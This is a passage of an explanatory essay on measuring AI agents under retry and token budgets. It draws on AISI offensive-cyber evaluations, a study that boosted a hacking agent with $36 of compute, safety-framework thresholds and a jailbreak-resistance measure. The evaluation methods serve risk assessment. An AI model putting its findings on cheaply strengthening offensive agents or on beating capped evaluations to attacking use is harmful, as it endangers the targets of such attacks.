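A bound from failed attempts applies only up to the cap on those attempts. If Agent B failed a thousand times at a $5 cap, the upper bound on F($5) would be 0.3 percent, even though F($8) is 50 percent.

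In the narrow cyber tasks used by AISI, which cover single skills instead of whole attacks, roughly 8 percent of tasks are solved only late. These would have looked impossible with a cap below 10 million tokens, although many attackers could afford the average attempt at the 50-million-token limit, which costs about $10.

AISI also tests agents on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, however many times the agent tried.

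McFadyen and colleagues tested whether success was still rising at the largest budgets. They ran five attempts per task, with a cap of 50 million tokens on 71 narrow tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. They extrapolated from the gain over the last doubling before the cap, and called growth weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models tested on the narrow tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher with budgets of 100 million tokens or more.

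Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, which was scored by the share of 32 steps completed. The other two had levelled off, probably because the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean that an agent is stuck or that it has little left to do, and only the height of the curve distinguishes the two.

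We should expect agents to solve long tasks late in a run. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a lot of variation, and tasks that would take a human about an hour took millions of tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may include the most damaging attacks.

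AISI measures a model's cyber capability by the length of task, in human time, at which the model has an 80 percent chance of success. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher budget. An assessor who used the lower cap would underestimate both the present risk and how quickly it was growing.

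These results do not show how an attacker should divide a large budget. Ten attempts of 3 million tokens each cannot produce a solution that takes 30 million, but two attempts of 50 million might do better than one of 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several short ones on other kinds of tasks, but not on the cyber tests.

### What a small compute budget can add

An attacker can also spend money on improving the agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a fixed amount of computing could improve an agent's performance. The agent used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and attempted 36 test exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students. Without modification, it solved 58 percent in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds of interaction.

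The attacker had eight hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, which cost less than $36. The attacker could spend this on more attempts, longer attempts, better instructions, further training or a redesigned agent, but could not get help from a stronger model or an outside expert. The best use of the budget improved performance by more than 40 percent relative to the original agent, which would bring the success rate to at least about 81 percent.

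Wei and colleagues used pass@k to score targets that the attacker can reset or copy, and the success rate of a single attempt to score targets that retain changes from earlier attempts. The large gain came from targets that can be reset or copied. An attacker with only one chance at the target has to make all the improvements beforehand, and these gained less for the compute they used.

Wei and colleagues trained a model on 33 of its own successful runs. Longer training raised the success rate of a single attempt on the exercises used for development, but it made the model's attempts more alike, which lowered pass@k for large k. An attacker who can retry many times might therefore do better with the model trained for less time, though the longer-trained one might be the better choice for a single attempt.

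For targets that can be reset, the agent did better when the model used its last failed attempt to rewrite its instructions for the next one than when it retried independently. Attempts that build on earlier failures are not independent, so the formula for pass@k does not apply to them. A risk estimate from independent attempts can therefore be too low even if the evaluator makes as many attempts as the attacker would.

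The gain was measured on one older model and fairly easy exercises, so it is a poor guide to what $36 would add to a current agent. Wei and colleagues make a more general recommendation that evaluators increase the number and length of attempts until the success rate stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. They report that in earlier assessments OpenAI used 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes used 10 for o1. Of these, only the o1 assessment also varied the length of an attempt.

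### Attempts and budgets in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that define when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum acknowledges that thresholds for these risks can be difficult to set and test.

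*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the company's highest cyber threshold, Critical, without mentioning attempts or budgets. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded from benchmarks and expert-supervised tests together that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level.

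The tests behind that conclusion do state attempts or budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives these details:

| Part of the report | Attempts or budget stated |
|---|---|
| Critical cyber threshold | None |
| ExploitBench (known browser-engine flaws) | Five attempts per flaw, with full credit if any attempt fully succeeds |
| ExploitGym (known flaws in a wider range of software) | Success rate by number of output tokens, up to a cap |
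| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | One attempt, and any success in four with the tokens added together |
| Expert-supervised browser test | 29 hours to the first success, then 12 more for the official release |
| Resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks | Chance that the model resists all n attempts, for different values of n |

The SRE-Bench entry comes close to reporting the probability of success within a given budget. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2 percent of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 percent, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. The jailbreak test plots the defender's chance of withstanding n attempts, so one minus that value is the attacker's chance of getting through. OpenAI could report its cyber results in the same way.

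The threshold is about whether a model *can* do something, so a single success is strong evidence that the model meets it, but no number of failures can prove that it doesn't. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, partly because longer runs might reveal more. Astra's first success in the browser test was on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took 29 hours, so an evaluator who had stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

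Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes its chemical and biological thresholds in terms of the help a model could provide. The lower threshold concerns whether the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic reports its cyber evaluations in a separate section from the tests required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks.

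AISI wrote in March 2026 that some organisations report limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but that the practice was "not yet consistent". Readers need these limits to judge whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test stopped too soon. To estimate risk, they also need the number of attempts at each task and a separate result for each task.

A developer could include a budget in the threshold, for example by requiring stronger safeguards once an attacker with $10,000 has at least a 10 percent chance of success against a specified target. One success in a modest number of attempts could be enough to show that a model has crossed this threshold. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it has not would take about $280,000 of failed attempts at that target, or 28 times the attacker's budget. If the threshold were a 50 percent chance, about $43,000 would be enough. Both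 figures assume that the attacker uses the same agent and cutoff as the evaluator, so a better-equipped attacker would call for a wider margin.

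## How should agents with different retry budgets be compared?

In a single run of up to $20, Agent B solves its task 50 percent of the time and Agent A 40 percent. The order reverses if each agent can restart at its own best cutoff. With $20 in total, Agent A succeeds 88 percent of the time and Agent B 75 percent. Solving the task costs $10 on average with Agent A and $16 with Agent B.

Set-up costs can reverse the order again. If every attempt costs an extra s dollars, a solve costs 10 + 10s dollars with Agent A and 16 + 2s with Agent B, so Agent B is cheaper when s is above 75 cents. For someone with exactly $20, Agent B becomes the better choice when s is above about 43 cents, because the money then covers at most 13 attempts by Agent A, at least one of which succeeds 74.6 percent of the time, but still covers two by Agent B.

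An evaluator therefore has to fix the total budget, the retry rules and how much of the budget set-up uses before ranking these two agents. Other pairs of agents rank in the same order under any budget.

### Rankings that hold at any budget

Suppose Agent C's success curve is never below Agent D's. If Agent C uses whatever restart policy suits Agent D, each of its attempts is at least as likely to succeed before the cutoff and takes no longer on average. Agent C therefore does at least as well with any retry budget, provided that both agents take the same time to set up, attempts are independent and the verifier is reliable.

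Economists call this relationship first-order stochastic dominance. One program dominates another exactly when everyone who prefers shorter runtimes would choose it, according to Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*. They found few such cases in the 2023 International SAT Competition, a contest between satisfiability solvers. The winner dominated only two rivals, which had ranked 8th and 16th. It nearly dominated the 21st-ranked solver as well, beating it at every time limit above about 10 seconds, and fewer than 10 percent of all solutions came sooner than that.

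Restarts can make one agent dominate another even when their single-run curves cross. Eight $1 attempts by Agent A all fail 43 percent of the time, while one $8 attempt by Agent B fails 50 percent of the time. With free restarts, Agent A is ahead at every budget from $1 upward, but a set-up cost above about 17 cents makes the curves cross again. In a similar example in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a greedy search restarted every five steps dominates all the other programs. The textbook counts each restart as one step, although a restart may take more work than that.

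Dominance has to hold on each task, not just on the benchmark's average. An agent that always solves the same 45 percent of tasks and never solves the rest has a higher average curve than an equally fast agent that solves each task with probability 0.40, but it falls behind once both can retry.

### Expected runtime with restarts

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform for benchmarking programs that search for the minimum of a numerical function. To compare programs with very different success rates, the platform counts how many times a run evaluates the function before it reaches a target value, and models each program as restarting until a run succeeds. The expected runtime then has the same formula as the expected cost per success, so the estimate is the total number of evaluations divided by the number of successful runs. The platform also simulates restarts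 by resampling recorded runs, much like the replay method described earlier.

A companion paper, also titled *COCO* (2016), calls this approach "budget-free". Extra restarts increase a program's success rate, but the added successes come at longer runtimes, so the assessment generally stays the same. For example, one evaluator might give Agent A three $1 attempts and another might give it ten. They would measure success rates of 27 and 65 percent on average, but both would be estimating the same cost of $10 per solve.

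The measure still depends on the cap for each attempt. If an evaluator lets every unsuccessful attempt run to $20, a solve costs $37.75 with Agent A and $28 with Agent B, even though Agent A is cheaper for anyone who can restart sooner. Hansen and colleagues warn that simulated restarts may misrepresent a program if the benchmark imposed the cap. The result is likely to be too pessimistic at or beyond the cap when fewer than half of the runs succeed. They also warn about small samples, since 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none.

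COCO treats about 15 variants of a function as repetitions of one problem, which requires the variants to be similarly hard. Tasks in an agent benchmark rarely are similarly hard, so the calculation should use repeated attempts at the same task. An evaluator can then calculate the ratio of the two agents' costs on each task and take the geometric mean of the ratios, which keeps one expensive task from dominating the result. Tasks that either agent never solves need to be counted separately, because their ratios are zero, infinite or undefined.

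### Penalized average runtime

Solver contests often give each program one run per problem, so they need a way to score failures. A common choice is the *penalized average runtime*, or PAR. With a cap κ and a penalty factor c, it is the average over all problems of

τ = T if T ≤ κ, and τ = cκ otherwise.

The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* rules set c = 2 and a cap of 5,000 seconds for the main contest, so an unsolved problem counts as 10,000 seconds. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) uses the same measure, PAR-2, to judge solvers that a language model has partly rewritten.

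In one run with a $20 cap, the expected PAR-2 score is $27.10 for Agent A and $24 for Agent B, so Agent B ranks first. With a $5 cap, the scores are $9.10 and $10, so Agent A ranks first. Any penalty factor c of 1 or more gives the same order at each cap.

The cap also mattered more than the penalty in the 2023 SAT data. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown found that the winner stayed first at the official cap for every penalty factor they tried. With the usual factor of 2 and a cap below about 1,000 seconds, the fourth-ranked solver would have won.

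PAR scores from different caps are hard to compare because a higher cap can improve an agent's score. Raising the cap from $9 to $10 lowers Agent A's PAR-2 score from $16.30 to $15.10 because fewer attempts incur the penalty.

A fixed penalty factor c also misrepresents retries. Someone who keeps trying after a failure at the cutoff κ has spent κ and still expects to spend the full cost of a solve, M. The matching penalty factor is 1 + M/κ, which is 11 for Agent A's $1 attempts and 3 for Agent B's $8 attempts, so no single value of c is right for both agents.

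### Utility functions

A third approach is to state how much a solution is worth at each runtime. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) starts from six axioms, such as preferring a solution to no solution and never preferring a slower solution to a faster one. It proves that anyone who accepts them must rank programs by expected utility, E[u(T)], where T is the runtime and the utility function u never increases with T.

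The function depends on what the user knows about the budget. The table applies three of their functions to a single run of each agent, for a small and a larger budget κ:

| What the user knows | Utility of a solution that costs t | A and B, κ = $5 | A and B, κ = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget is exactly κ | 1 up to κ, then 0 | 0.10 and 0 | 0.40 and 0.50 |
| The budget is equally likely to be any amount up to κ | 1 − t/κ up to κ, then 0 | 0.08 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.30 |
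| The budget averages κ | e^(−t/κ) | 0.12 and 0.10 | 0.28 and 0.34 |

For these two agents, the budget's size matters more than the utility function's shape, but in other comparisons the shape matters too. For example, when the 2022 paper rescored the parallel contest of the 2021 SAT Competition, each utility function produced a different top three.

Utility can also be measured in dollars. If a solution is worth v dollars and the user pays for all computing, an attempt with cutoff t has an expected profit of v · F(t) − E[min(T, t)]. With one attempt and v between $10 and $17.50, Agent A's best option is a $1 cutoff, which has an expected profit of 0.1v − 1. Agent B's $8 attempt has an expected profit of 0.5v − 8, which is higher when v exceeds $17.50. With unlimited retries, the expected profits are v − 10 for Agent A and v − 16 for Agent B, so Agent A is better whenever the task is worth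 attempting.

Ranking programs by their average runtime, with failures counted at the cap, is flawed because it corresponds to setting v = 0 in the same formula, which gives a solution no value. An agent that quits immediately would then get the best possible score.

The main difficulty with utility functions is choosing one. In the 2022 paper's comparison of 972 configurations of a satisfiability solver, choosing the best configuration for the wrong function could lose up to 37 percent of the available utility. A user who is unsure can calculate each program's *regret*, the gap between its utility and that of the best program, over a range of plausible budgets. In the 2023 SAT data, the 4th-ranked solver never had a large regret as the cap varied, so it was a safer choice than the winner for a user who did not know how much time they would have.

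Utility is easier to estimate than expected runtime. Very long runs contribute almost nothing to it, so an evaluator can estimate it from capped runs even if the mean runtime is infinite. The theorem in the 2022 paper guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence from 666 runs. For the exponential function in the table, this requires a cap of about three times the average budget. Smaller samples will often be enough, since the guarantee covers the worst case, but most agent evaluations make only a handful of attempts.

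### One success or every success

Pass@k suits a user who can retry freely and recognise a correct result. For users who need the agent to work every time, the corresponding measure is *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. It equals p^k for a task with success probability p. If c of m recorded attempts succeeded, the standard estimate is C(c, k)/C(m, k), the share of possible sets of k recorded attempts that contain only successes.

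Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks in one attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent in all five. If all tasks had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 88 and 0.5 percent. The actual figures are closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

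Agents can rank very differently by reliability than by occasional success. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time, while Claude Opus 5 solved 48 percent every time. The gap was smaller in a single attempt, where Opus 5 solved 67 percent and Qwen 52 percent. Even with only three attempts, scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, were two to three times higher when one success was enough (pass@3) than when every attempt had to succeed (pass^3).

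For a business that issues refunds, pass^k is the more relevant measure because a second attempt does not undo a wrong refund. But pass^k describes repeated attempts at one task. If Opus 5 were given twenty different tasks drawn at random from this benchmark, it would complete all twenty about 0.03 percent of the time (0.665^20).

### Equal attempts are not equal budgets

Two evaluations can both report pass@4 but allow very different amounts of work. With a cap of $5 per attempt, four attempts cost at most $20, and pass@4 is 34 percent for Agent A and zero for Agent B. With a cap of $20 per attempt, four attempts can cost up to $80, and the ranking reverses, with Agent A at 87 percent and Agent B at 94 percent.

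The budget for a single attempt also varies widely in practice. McFadyen and colleagues collected the limits used in published evaluations and converted them to tokens. The conversions are approximate because some evaluators had limited turns and others hours. The limits ranged from 473,000 to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a 34-fold difference, and from 932,000 to 7.3 million on TerminalBench. They recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets, with the same budget for each model at every point.

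Giving both agents the same cutoff would be unfair, since a $1 cutoff would stop Agent B before it could succeed and a $20 cutoff would waste most of Agent A's money. A fairer comparison gives each agent the same total budget and lets its developers choose the restart policy, using tasks outside the test. The result then describes the agent together with its policy, which is what a customer would use.

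Methods that combine several attempts need the same treatment. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested five ways of using Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require looking up several facts:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3% | 9,162 | 23,974 |
| One attempt, then a revision of the answer | 39.2% | 12,399 | 31,716 |
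| Majority vote of three attempts | 44.4% | 27,846 | 63,098 |
| Three attempts that the model combines | 42.8% | 35,398 | 83,453 |
| Up to seven attempts, with criticism after each | 46.0% | 46,567 | 101,310 |

The most accurate method cost the most per correct answer, and a single attempt cost the least. On these averages, only having the model combine three attempts is clearly a poor choice, because majority voting was more accurate and cheaper. Even that comparison is uncertain, since accuracy varied by about 4 points between runs of the experiment. The seven-attempt method also had an unfair advantage, because it stopped as soon as its answer matched the reference answer, which a user would not have.

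On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revising the answer was more accurate than allowing up to seven attempts (85.9 percent compared with 84.7) and used fewer tokens. A developer who chose a method by its HotPotQA accuracy alone would have picked the worse one for GSM8K.

### Tokens, dollars and hours

The unit of measurement can also change the ranking. Suppose Agent A uses 10 million tokens per solve at $1 per million, and Agent B uses 4 million at $4 per million. Agent B is better by tokens, but Agent A is cheaper, since a solve costs $10 with Agent A and $16 with Agent B.

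The time to a solution depends on how many attempts run at once. Suppose each attempt by either agent costs $10 an hour. If attempts run one after another, Agent A takes an hour on average to solve the task and Agent B takes 96 minutes. If Agent A runs twenty $1 attempts in parallel, it has an 88 percent chance of a solution within six minutes, while Agent B needs at least 48 minutes. But the parallel attempts cost the full $20, while running up to twenty in sequence and stopping at the first success would cost $8.78 on average.

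Solver contests handle differences in budget by keeping separate rankings. In the SAT Competition, parallel solvers have a limit of 1,000 seconds of elapsed time on a machine with 64 virtual cores, so they can use up to 64,000 seconds of core time on one problem. The 2025 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a related contest, ranks sequential solvers by processor time and parallel solvers by elapsed time. In slides from the French laboratory CRIL, its organisers count about 200 possible rankings once they include the types of problem and the rules for accepting answers, not counting the choice of scoring method, such as PAR.

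### Differences that are only noise

Even with equal budgets and a suitable measure, a small lead may be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues analysed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that an agent's score typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across full benchmark runs. Two equally good agents with one run each would therefore differ by at least 3 points about 16 percent of the time.

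By one calculation, with typical variation, an evaluator needs 2 runs of each agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36.

The software around the model can affect scores far more than this noise does. With a simple agent program, the models Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview solved 63.5 and 31.4 percent of tasks. With another program, R2E-Gym, they solved 34.9 and 34.4 percent. Devstral-2's lead shrank from 32 points to half a point, so the ranking applies to a model and its software together.

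More attempts at the same tasks cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the variance of an average success rate over M tasks, with N attempts at each, is

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the success probability p between tasks. Suppose 100 tasks have success probabilities from the Beta(0.5, 2) distribution used earlier. The standard error is 4.0 percentage points with one attempt per task and 2.6 with five, and it never falls below 2.1 however many attempts the evaluator adds. To reduce it further, the evaluator needs more tasks. When two agents attempt the same tasks, part of this error cancels out of the difference between them, provided they tend to find the same tasks hard.

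### Trends that depend on the budget

Comparisons over time have the same problem as comparisons between agents. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the leading models' cyber time horizon, at 80 percent success, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI held every model to a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years would be comparable, and acknowledged that this limit understated what the models could do.

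The same token limit affects some models more than others. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while older models gained less, so the recent trend in AISI's results is about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. If a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months followed a 60 percent steeper trend, it would double about every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a different set of models.

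Newer models gain more from a larger budget, probably because much of their progress is on tasks that can take many tokens. A low limit understates that progress. In comparisons by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on most of them the additional tasks tended to be harder. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six.

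The 60 percent figure is uncertain, though the direction of the effect is more certain. AISI's longest task would take a human 12 hours, so its 14-hour horizon for the leading models at 50 million tokens is an extrapolation. According to the earlier AISI post, horizons could not be calculated without the lower limit because success rates were too high. To keep results comparable over time, evaluators can retain the old limit and publish a second trend at a higher one.

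### A reporting table

The following table lists the entries a reader needs to compare two agents under a different budget, using Agents A and B as an example. The hours assume each agent spends $10 an hour and makes one attempt at a time. For a benchmark, an evaluator would publish these entries for each task and then the averages.

| Entry | What to report | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
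| Agent | Model, software, version and settings | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |
| Verifier | How often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones | Never | Never |
| Feedback | Whether the agent learns that a submission is correct | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts | Number per task, and the cap on each | Exact probabilities, $20 cap | Exact probabilities, $20 cap |
| Success in one attempt | Rates at several budgets, here $1, $5, $10 and $20 | 10%, 10%, 40%, 40% | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% |
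| Growth at the cap | Gain from the last doubling of the budget | None | None |
| Restart policy | Cutoff, and the data used to choose it | $1, from the known curve | $8, from the known curve |
| Set-up cost | Cost per attempt outside the runtime | $0 | $0 |
| Expected cost per solve | Average under the restart policy, set-up included | $10 | $16 |
| Success with retries | Rates at several total budgets, here $8, $20 and $40 | 57%, 88%, 99% | 50%, 75%, 97% |
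| Reliability | Chance that all of k attempts succeed, here five with a $20 cap | 1% | 3% |
| Time | Average hours per solve, and attempts run at once | 1 hour, one at a time | 1.6 hours, one at a time |
| Prices | Tokens per solve and price per million tokens | 10 million at $1 | 4 million at $4 |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent intervals that allow for the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts | None, because the probabilities are exact | None, because the probabilities are exact |
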